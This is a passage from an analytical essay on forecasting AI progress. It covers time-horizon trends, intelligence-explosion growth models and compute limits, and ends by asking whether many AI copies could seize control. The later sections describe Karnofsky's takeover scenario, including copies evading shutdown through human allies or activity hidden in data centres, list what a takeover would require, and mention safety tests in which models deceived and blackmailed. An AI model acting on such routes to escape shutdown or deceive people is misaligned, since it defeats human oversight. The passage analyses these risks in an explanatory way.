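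The table also assumes that whatever has driven the trend will continue. Kinniment said in the same interview that the pace depends on better hardware, better software and enough training data. The earlier compute figures allow a rough estimate of how a slowdown would affect horizons. Effective compute that grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from training compute, multiplied by threefold from algorithms) doubles 3.9 times a year, while horizons on the slow trend double 1.9 times. Suppose that budgets stop rising, so that training compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, by a factor of 1.49 a year, and that horizons continue to follow effective compute in the same proportion.

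- If algorithms keep improving at their old rate, horizons double about every 12 months. Month-long tasks arrive in 2029 and year-long ones in 2033.
- If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as compute, horizons double about every 26 months. Month-long tasks then arrive in 2033 and year-long ones in 2041.

Both cases start from the slow trend and assume an immediate slowdown, which hasn't happened. They don't predict when spending will level off. But a forecaster who extends METR's line for a decade relies on growth in compute as much as one who counts chips, even though the calculation doesn't include compute.

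### A curve that levels off

An exponential trend and the early part of an S-curve look alike, so the same data can fit both and lead to very different forecasts. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, or logistic S-curve, to the horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data up to November 2025. A sigmoid rises ever faster until its inflection point, then slows and approaches a ceiling. Their best fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Kwa and colleagues had fitted the same kind of curve and placed the inflection far in the future.

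Ge and colleagues report an average squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but the two curves were fitted to minimize different errors. The sigmoid minimizes the error in the horizon itself, while METR's line minimizes the error in its logarithm. Suppose one model has a true horizon of two minutes and another has a true horizon of 160. A curve that doubles the first is off by two minutes, for a squared error of 4. A curve that is 20% too high on the second is off by 32 minutes, for a squared error of 1,024. The second miss is far worse in minutes, even though the first is worse on a logarithmic scale. Ge and colleagues scored both curves on the error in the horizon itself, so their sigmoid was bound to do well, and it also has an extra adjustable parameter. They say that the comparison isn't fair, and that they want to show how fragile the exponential forecast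 is rather than prove a plateau.

Later models offer a better test of the sigmoid. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this one reaches around June 2025. On METR's original tasks, the leading models released near that date had horizons of 94 minutes (o3, in April) and 109 minutes (Grok 4, in July). The curve runs close to the data, so its ceiling must be about twice those values, between 3 and 3.6 hours.

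Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, had scored 4.8 hours on those tasks, although its interval extended down to 1.8. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the new tasks. The change of tasks explains some of that difference. GPT-5's score rose 55% with the change, and raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion gives roughly 5 to 5.6 hours. Opus 4.6's central estimate is more than twice that, and only the bottom of its interval comes near. The simple sigmoid therefore probably failed within weeks of publication.

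Ge and colleagues also offer a second model, which has fit later results better. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the reasoning that developers began to train into it with o1, each following its own S-curve. Because reasoning takes off as the language model's contribution levels off, the product can look exponential for years. In their fit, the language model's contribution passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning passed its own in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then flattens. METR's tasks stopped giving reliable readings two months before the forecasts diverge, so they can't be used to tell which forecast is right. In this model, exponential progress continues only as long as someone keeps finding new technologies as productive as reasoning was, which the history of the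 field gives some reason to expect but the trend line does not.

METR rejects logistic forecasts for a different reason. It sees no sign of slowing, and while growth is still speeding up, tiny changes in the data can shift the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

### Twice as capable, on which scale?

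Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the 50% horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, a factor of 61. Epoch AI tracks general progress with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on that index and GPT-5 scores 150, a gain of 19%.

The 19% means little, because the zero of the index is arbitrary. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the gaps unchanged but turn the 19% into 11%. The index can show whether the gaps grow, and by Epoch AI's count in September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. METR's horizons grew exponentially over roughly the same period. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, each doubling of the horizon went with a gain of about four points on the index, so steady growth in the index and exponential growth in the horizon may describe the same progress.

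The slope of the trend on the index can also change. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving its successors), METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence came from three unreleased models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.6 times the old one, also fits well. The two readings imply different dates for reaching higher scores. Outsiders can't easily choose between them because, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly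 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported, Anthropic had the most important evidence redacted.

METR has also tried measuring capability in dollars, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The improvement since GPT-5 has no doubling time on this scale, because a horizon that starts at $0 cannot reach $3,300 by doubling.

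These differences matter when a forecaster turns a trend into a multiple of capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) states that AI systems are becoming over three times more capable each year, and that by 2030 they will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. These figures extrapolate METR's 80% time horizons, assuming they double every seven months. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which would take a little over seven years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and end in 2030, so the arithmetic is right.

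It describes the length of a task. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and 200 times that is 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The prediction is that in 2030 an AI system will complete, 80% of the time, a well-defined software task that takes a skilled newcomer two weeks. That would be a major change for the software industry, and on the recent trend it would come well before 2030. But the prediction doesn't imply that the system will be 5,000 times greater on any other measure. If the Epoch index kept rising by 14 points a year from GPT-5's score, it would reach about 216 in 2030, only 1.7 times GPT-4's score.

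## What happens to the date if AI speeds up its own development?

Every date so far assumes that the doubling time is fixed or changes only when people change their budgets and methods. But AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. If they come to do most of it, each improvement will add to the research effort behind the next, and the doubling time should fall. That would bring the predicted date forward, and under some assumptions the formula gives an infinite value on a specific date.

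### Infinitely many doublings in 40 months

Suppose capability doubles in 4 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24 and the twentieth about 16 days. The total is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

however many doublings one adds. At a constant 4 months, the same period has room for ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase.

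| Each doubling takes | Ten doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| the same time | 40 months | no final date |
| 1% less | 38 months | 400 months |
| 5% less | 32 months | 80 months |
| 10% less | 26 months | 40 months |
| 25% less | 15 months | 16 months |

For the first few doublings, it is hard to tell slightly shrinking doubling times from constant ones. If each doubling takes 1% less time than the one before, growth is less than two months ahead of steady growth after ten doublings. Unlike steady growth, however, it would fit infinitely many doublings in before a fixed date.

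In the worked example, compute had to double 9.6 times at 7 months each to match all human brains. Suppose the forecaster counts better software as extra compute, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Parity then arrives after 3.7 years instead of 5.6, and a billion times humanity's level after 5.7 years instead of 23. The doubling times now add up to less than 70 months, however many doublings are needed. A forecaster who accepts this assumption doesn't need to worry about the brain's FLOP/s or the choice of multiple, but has to defend the 10%, since at 5% the limit is 140 months.

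### The doomsday date of 1960

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of AI progress, recalls this episode at the start because hyperbolic growth has been proposed again, this time for software.

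In the simplest hyperbolic growth, a quantity is proportional to 1 divided by the time left until a final date, so it doubles whenever the time left halves. World population was about 3 billion in 1960, 67 years before the curve's final date, so the curve gives 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion in 2010 and 24 billion in 2018. Population reached 6 billion only a few years after 1993. But it was about 7 billion in 2010 and is a little over 8 billion in 2026.

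The curve reflected the reasonable idea that people can cooperate, so a larger population can find more ways to feed itself and grow faster still. The economist Michael Kremer later modeled a similar loop, in which more people have more ideas and better technology supports more people. For most of history, extra food did lead to more people. Then parents in richer and better-educated societies began to have fewer children, and the gains from technology raised incomes instead. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Under the hyperbola, it would have kept rising with the population.

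The growth stopped because one link in the loop changed, not because of famine or a shortage of land. That link had held for so long that the curve fitted two millennia of data. A forecaster who fits a similar curve to a few years of AI progress has much less evidence that every link will hold.

### The growth law and the returns ratio

The argument for AI has a more explicit mechanism. In September 2026, 22 authors, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, published a working paper on it. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary for policymakers, notes that only thousands of people work on research and development (R&D) for the most advanced AI. Developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more workers. Those systems would help build better successors,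 which would increase the effective workforce again. An "intelligence explosion" in this sense compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

The paper itself, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, takes its growth law from the economics of innovation. Li and colleagues set it out as follows:

rate of improvement = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

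A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when labour is added, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is proportional to the quality of the software, so E equals a constant times A.

When the software doubles in quality, the extra labour multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of new ideas multiplies it by 2^(−β). The outcome depends on the returns ratio, r = λ ÷ β. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the previous one, so the total time for all doublings is finite, as in the 40-month example. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and there is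 no date by which all the doublings are complete.

The central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give r = 1.39. Each doubling of quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 because it increases research labour, and by 0.50 because new ideas become harder to find. The combined effect is a factor of 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that nine doublings would take seventeen months, compared with more than forty at a constant pace.

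The value of λ is high. Economists who study research usually set it at 1 or below, because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Only r determines whether there is a final date, but the timing also depends on λ and β separately. Halving both leaves r at 1.39, but each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, which moves the final date from 19 months after full automation to almost 36.

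Nobody knows whether r is above or below 1. One estimate that Chan and colleagues cite has a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues chose a distribution to match that interval, which gave a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases the median wait was 17.3 months, but 15% of the waits were longer than five years. Overall, there is about a 63% chance of reaching the final date within five years and a 26% chance of never reaching it. The average wait is infinite even among the cases where the explosion is certain, because the wait is so long when r is only slightly above 1. All these waits start when AI research is fully automated, which hasn't happened yet.

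Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction of infinite progress, and they note that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. The model may still be useful for some of the doublings before that, but it doesn't give the number.

### One law, several dates

Li and colleagues show that the predicted date depends on what "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means. If it describes the growth rate at the start, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months, because growth accelerates, and the law reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the law reaches infinity after 19.00 months. The phrase could also mean that the software would double in 4.5 months if it kept improving by the same absolute amount each month, in which case the law reaches infinity after 11.54 months. Forecasts that use the same law,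 the same two exponents and the same figure of 4.5 months can therefore differ by more than seven months.

Progress also comes in steps at unpredictable times. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate ideas. Each idea improves the software by a fixed proportion and arrives after a random wait, and ideas come faster as the software improves. The randomness doesn't change whether the explosion happens, which still depends on r, but it gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one.

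| Each idea improves the software by | Average wait | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 900% (a tenfold jump) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

The effects of many small ideas average out, but if progress depends on a few large ones, the date is a matter of chance. Li and colleagues stress that these cases illustrate the mathematics and that no data establish how large an idea is.

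Watching the process gives limited warning. In this model, the remaining wait is always uncertain by the same proportion, even for an observer who knows every parameter. It also takes time to tell acceleration from steady growth. If each idea improves quality by 1%, an ideal observer who sees every idea arrive could distinguish the two, with a 5% chance of error, after about 6.6 months, when ten months remain on average. If each idea doubles quality, the same test takes about 17 months, when fewer than two remain. A government that needed a year to prepare and wanted to be 95% sure of being ready would have to start while the expected doubling time was still 5.6 months, which is before the calculation begins, at 4.5 months.

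### The time it takes to go round the loop

The growth law assumes that an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, developers first have to train, test and deploy a model. When Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the law, however short, growth no longer becomes infinite by a finite date for any value of r. Each round of improvement has to wait until the previous one is in use, so only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date.

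Software quality stays finite, but it still grows so fast that the difference might not matter to people living through it. With a delay of three months and r at 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that stage, software a thousand times better than today's would become a million times better than today's in 6.4 months, and a trillion times better after another 6.4 months.

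Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more general analysis. Growth can't reach infinity on a finite date unless the generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop, rapidly approaches zero. He finds that recent models based on economics make such growth look easier to achieve than it is, and that people have neglected a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity on a finite date. For example, the first doubling could take 4 months, the second 4 ÷ 2 months, the third 4 ÷ 3 months and so on. The doubling time falls towards zero, and a hundred doublings take only 21 months, but the total time has no upper limit as the doublings continue.

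Faster machines might also shorten the delay by training and testing their successors in days, then in hours. Progress would become infinite only if the delay kept shrinking forever, and at some point the time chips need to compute and signals need to travel would prevent that. So the final date in these models marks, at best, a period when progress is too fast for the models to describe, rather than a day when it becomes infinite.

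Developers can also divert a constant share of the automated researchers to other work, such as safety. Under the original law, this delays the final date but doesn't remove it. Diverting half would multiply the wait by 2^1.4, or about 2.6, from 16.65 months to 44.

### Davidson's gap

An influential earlier model, which Tom Davidson built at Open Philanthropy in 2023, ties the feedback loop to compute. He started from estimates like Cotra's of how much training compute an AI would need to do every cognitive task that people do. He then estimated how much less an AI would need to do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value. His best guess was a gap of four orders of magnitude in effective compute. He defined takeoff as the time developers take to cross that gap. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on software and chips and attracts more investment, so effective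 compute grows faster during takeoff. His median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years.

Four orders of magnitude are 13.3 doublings, so Davidson's median crossing time of three years requires a doubling every 2.7 months on average. On Epoch AI's central figures, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, which would cross the gap in 3.4 years without any feedback from AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's median therefore requires little more than a continuation of today's growth. Feedback matters more if budgets level off, because chips and algorithms alone would increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year, and the crossing would take just over six years.

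The size of the gap is a judgement, because nobody has measured how much compute separates an AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work from one that can do all of it. At the present pace, an error of one order of magnitude moves the crossing date by ten months.

Davidson later studied what software improvements could do alone. In 2025 he and Thomas Houlden held the supply of compute fixed and estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A 2026 working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek considers several feedback loops at once. AI could improve chip technology and chip production as well as software, as *three types of intelligence explosion* sets out. Together, these loops may be strong enough to sustain an acceleration even if each is too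 weak alone. The hardware loops are slower because they require building factories.

### Shrinking task horizons in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* when AI would match the best human programmers. One of its methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons until the horizon was long enough for that level of skill. The group considered a constant doubling time, but also gave substantial weight to a case in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

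The forecast assumed that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can do, would grow faster than exponentially, partly because later doublings may require fewer new skills. Going from one-day to two-day tasks may require new skills, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, while someone who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one. Also, if an AI eventually becomes able to do tasks of any length, its horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, which can't happen under exponential growth. The forecasters added the effect of AI-assisted research separately.

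In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique. He objected that the forecasters had neither derived the curve's shape from a theory nor tested it against past data, and that the curve fitted METR's past measurements poorly when run backwards. His strongest point was that evidence about where AI is now hardly changes the forecast when the curve has a built-in final date. The 40-month example shows why, taking a working year of 2,000 hours as the target.

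| Horizon today | Constant 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 seconds | 84 months | 36 months |
| 3.6 milliseconds | 124 months | 38 months |

An AI that could only do tasks lasting a few milliseconds would be less than a year behind one that could work for an hour.

Eli Lifland, who had led the timelines work, replied for the group. He acknowledged several of the errors, and the group changed the model. He defended the upward bend with the argument about long tasks and said the forecast had always depended partly on judgement. The group has since replaced the model.

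The group's argument is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually. It doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right amount, and titotal was right that the date depended mostly on these two assumptions. METR's trend has since become steeper, which is consistent with either a shrinking doubling time or a one-time increase in pace.

In the group's more recent work, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every scientific field. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses that figure in a model where AI does research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, with the same compute. In this model, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Gan treats the 18 months as a judgement from a worked example and repeats his main results with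 36 months.

### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to test whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

- **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, which gives a return of 1.
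- **The response of capability to better algorithms.** A model gains about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index each time algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.
- **The response of research to capability.** This is how much each extra point on the index adds to the effective research effort, and nobody has measured it well.

If the first two are fixed, the third must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

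A rough comparison uses Anthropic's staff survey, in which engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since studies found no clear benefit, so the gain works out at 9% per point. That makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6. The gain would have had to be about ninefold for the product to reach 1. Fourfold is very probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much the tools help them and engineering is only part of research.

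This is the best available estimate, but it depends on uncertain growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate by Anson Ho that algorithms, counted across the whole process of building a model, improve tenfold a year. If that is right and inputs grow at the same rate as before, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which is already below the reported 9%. But if research inputs have been growing fivefold a year, the threshold is more than 22%, well above the reported figure. Cunningham and colleagues think the response of research to capability is rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

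The laboratories publish other measures. The following come from GovAI, Cunningham and colleagues, and Li and colleagues.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 |
| Research decisions in which Claude did better than Anthropic's researchers | 50% for models of 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
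| Running time of OpenAI's coding agents per human workday | 3.1 workdays by mid-August 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding models | up 100-fold in six months |
| Productivity gain that technical workers reported to METR | 1.4 to 2 times |

These measures have all risen quickly, but most count activity. An engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as much progress, and a hundredfold increase can start from almost nothing. Anthropic acknowledged in September that it used its own models to rate how much of the work AI leads. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's researchers also had more compute, so one can't credit the extra experiments to the agents alone.

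The speed of progress would be better evidence. The closest measure is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. A strengthening loop could explain this, but so could more compute or a better training method. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave it a median chance of 20%, and people with strong forecasting records gave it 8%.

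### Would scarce compute stall it?

A laboratory can add millions of AI researchers far more quickly than it can add chips. In 2024, about 90% of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development went into experiments and other work, and the other 10% into the final training of models it released. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, the supply of chips will limit progress whether the laboratory has a thousand researchers or a million. But the same chips will support much faster progress if better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully or learn as much from smaller ones.

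Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute, using changes in the relative price of the two. Their results were inconclusive.

Another difficulty is that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs, as Hans Gundlach and others found. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they advance too far ahead of the available compute. An explosion in software would then stop until there was more compute. But they also suggest that Gundlach's finding may reflect what developers were looking for. Developers expected compute to keep growing, so they looked for algorithms that would suit large runs, and they might have found others if the supply had been fixed.

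AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training a model, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost none. Total compute falls by about half, and further progress on that process saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They think AI will help most where software can easily check the results, such as in making a program run faster, and less where researchers must judge which large change to try. An acceleration could therefore show up in coding and mathematics long before it reached the abilities needed for other work.

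If compute turns out to be the bottleneck, the date will again depend on hardware. AI progress could still run several times faster than before for a while, and higher revenue could pay for more chips, but chip production would eventually determine the pace. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to find out before then whether compute is the bottleneck. A laboratory could give randomly chosen teams more researchers, more compute, or both, and compare their progress. It could save money by using AI agents as the extra researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

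## Would passing the threshold put machines in control?

The last step of the argument is that control passes to AI systems once they have the abilities that go with a given amount of compute. The best case for this step relies on a very large number of machines about as capable as people, and doesn't require any of them to be smarter.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), starts from the fact that training a system takes far more computation than running it. After a developer has trained a human-level AI, the same hardware can run copies of it. He took his inputs from Cotra's framework, choosing values that suit an early arrival, around 2036. Training takes 10^30 FLOP, and one copy runs at 10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing the amount of work by the speed gives a time:

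10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The compute that went into one training run could therefore keep some 300 million copies of a human-level system working for a year. Karnofsky calls a system human-level if it can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He points out that 300 million is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, and their number might soon reach billions.

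Karnofsky then assumes, for the sake of argument, that the copies work together to overthrow humanity. People would try to switch them off, but he thinks a population that large would find somewhere safe from shutdown, either with the help of human allies who rent servers for it or by hiding its real activity inside a company's data centre. From there it could accumulate money, equipment and weapons until attacking it became too dangerous. It might not start from nothing, because owners who profit from AI will probably have already put it in charge of many robots and weapons. Rival companies and governments having their own AIs would not help if all the AIs side with one another. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly.

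Karnofsky addresses what such a population could do and deliberately leaves aside whether it would want to, so predicting takeover also requires an argument about the systems' aims.

The size of the population depends on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run each copy. If a human-level system took only as much training as Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same amount of compute would run about 160,000 copies for a year. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar estimate, that OpenAI could have run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once, each writing ten words a second. A system that took less compute to train would arrive sooner but with a much smaller population, at least until it got hold of other people's hardware. The length of the training run matters too. Hardware that did 10^30 FLOP in 100 days could run more than a billion copies at once. The developer would also need to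 have the hardware, or the money to rent it, after paying for the training. That is probably a small obstacle, since investors would be eager to fund a system that had just been shown to do human work.

### How many minds could the hardware run?

In 2016, Grace estimated how many minds all the world's hardware could run. She got fewer than 100 million on the most favourable assumptions, and between a hundred and a thousand or so using the median estimate of the brain's computing power. The numbers are larger for the AI chips that existed in January 2026, which had a combined capacity of roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

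| FLOP/s per mind | Minds on the AI chips of January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10^14 (Karnofsky) | 150 million |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith's best guess) | 15 million |
| 10^18 (AI Impacts' median) | 15,000 |

Counting the work that AI systems do avoids the brain estimate. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* counts GPT-5's work in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. GPT-5 produced an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a human one, OpenAI had the equivalent of 80 million human workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the count to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000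 to 300 million.

Dividing the same hardware's capacity by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain gives only about 100,000 workers, about 70 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million. (Epoch AI gives the difference as 500 times.) So GPT-5 probably needed much less compute for the work it could do than the brain figure implies. But it couldn't do most jobs from start to finish, and Epoch AI warns against reading the 7 million as the number of people it could replace.

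Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes an October 2026 report that finds the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could be enough to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, and billions on efficient open ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the hardware of about 2027 to run millions of copies of the model it trained, at 10 to 100 times human speed. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo's group, projects that a leading company will run a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its compute. At that speed, a copy does a year of thinking in about a week, although Amodei notes that it may have to wait for the physical world to respond.

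Karnofsky's population is therefore plausible in terms of hardware. Running 300 million copies at once takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, twice the computing capacity of the world's stock of chips in January 2026. At either of Epoch AI's recent growth rates, the stock should have passed that level in the second half of the year. No takeover followed. The chips belong to many owners, and nobody has yet shown a system that can do everything a remote worker can.

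### Chimpanzees, elephants and officials

Musk argues that once there is far more digital intelligence than biological, people won't be in charge of AI, just as chimpanzees aren't in charge of people. NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* quotes him from the July interview comparing the gap between AI and humans to the gap between AI and chimpanzees, though he presumably meant the one between humans and chimpanzees. He made the same argument in a conversation with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, released in October. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* reports that he thought human control would be impossible with a million times more digital intelligence than biological, and that he added, "So I hope the AI is nice to us."

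Elon Musk has drawn different lessons about AI from how humans treat other primates. In his conversation with Isaacson, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he said that AI might have little interest in controlling humans, just as people don't generally go into the forest to interfere with chimpanzees. But in an earlier interview with Axios, he said that once humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into very small habitats. The earlier remark better fits what happened to chimpanzees, which lost much of their forest because people wanted land and timber, even though no one bore them ill will.

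Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, objects that the human advantage over chimpanzees comes from a step that nobody can repeat. People gained symbolic language and the ability to build on what earlier generations learned, which chimpanzees almost entirely lack. People facing a more intelligent machine would still be able to talk, study it and organize against it. This is a good objection to treating intelligence as a scale with equal steps, but machines could have other kinds of advantages. Epoch AI points out that millions of digital workers might share whatever each of them learns, which no human workforce can do.

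Neuron counts are one way to test whether quantity alone brings control. In *The Elephant Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted about 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant. A person has about 86 billion, and a chimpanzee probably has about 28 billion. People dominate both animals, though they have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees and only a third as many as elephants.

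Nearly 98% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Elephants have only 5.6 billion in the cerebral cortex, which matters more for reasoning and planning, while people have about 16 billion. That could explain why elephants aren't in control, but long-finned pilot whales aren't either, and they appear to have around 37 billion cortical neurons, by an estimate that Mortensen and colleagues published in 2014. Whales have no hands and live in water, where it is hard to make a fire or keep a tool.

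We can't infer who will control whom from a ratio of hardware. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, yet humans control elephants. But neurons aren't equivalent to FLOP/s, and an elephant's brain can't be given better software the way a computer can, so a large quantity of compute could still be dangerous.

Human governments are a better comparison in one respect, because the rulers and the ruled have the same kind of brain. Around 1900, the Indian Civil Service administered nearly 300 million people with roughly a thousand officials, nearly all British, or about 0.0003% of the brains. The officials ruled through Indian soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, and had an army and a navy behind them. British rule ended in 1947 partly because Britain could no longer count on Indian cooperation.

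Musk's claim that a party with 1% of the intelligence won't be in charge of the other 99% is about shares of a total, and small shares have governed large ones for most of recorded history. He could fairly reply that no official was a million times cleverer than his subjects, and that nobody has seen a gap like the one he is describing. But that would be a different argument, about how good each system is.

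### What control needs besides compute

The officials had organization, access to force and subjects who mostly complied. An AI takeover would need similar things.

1. The systems need abilities they can use reliably outside a test. A plan with ten stages and a 50% chance at each succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% for each stage it succeeds about one time in three. Systems that can retry unnoticed have better odds, but an attempt that people notice may be the last one they allow.
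2. In the usual story, the systems' aims conflict with people's. Anthropic has seen models resort to deception and even blackmail in simulations of extreme situations, as NDTV notes, though the company stressed that these were safety tests and not examples of real-world use. Conflict may not be necessary. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control simply because companies and governments come to depend less and less on human workers and citizens.
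3. They need hardware, money, energy and eventually factories or weapons. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a system that had complete control of its developer's machines would still hold only a minority of the world's chips.
4. The copies have to act together. Copies of one model have had the same training, which should help, but they work for different owners under different instructions, and they would have to agree on a plan without any of them giving it away.
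5. People have to fail to stop them. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and for now human workers provide all of these. Until robots can do it, machines that seized power would depend on people's cooperation much as the British did in India.

AI systems have tended to become more capable with more compute. More compute also allows more copies of a system to run, and these copies could cooperate or earn money by doing paid work. It has little effect on the systems' goals or on how people would respond.

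### Intelligence and power

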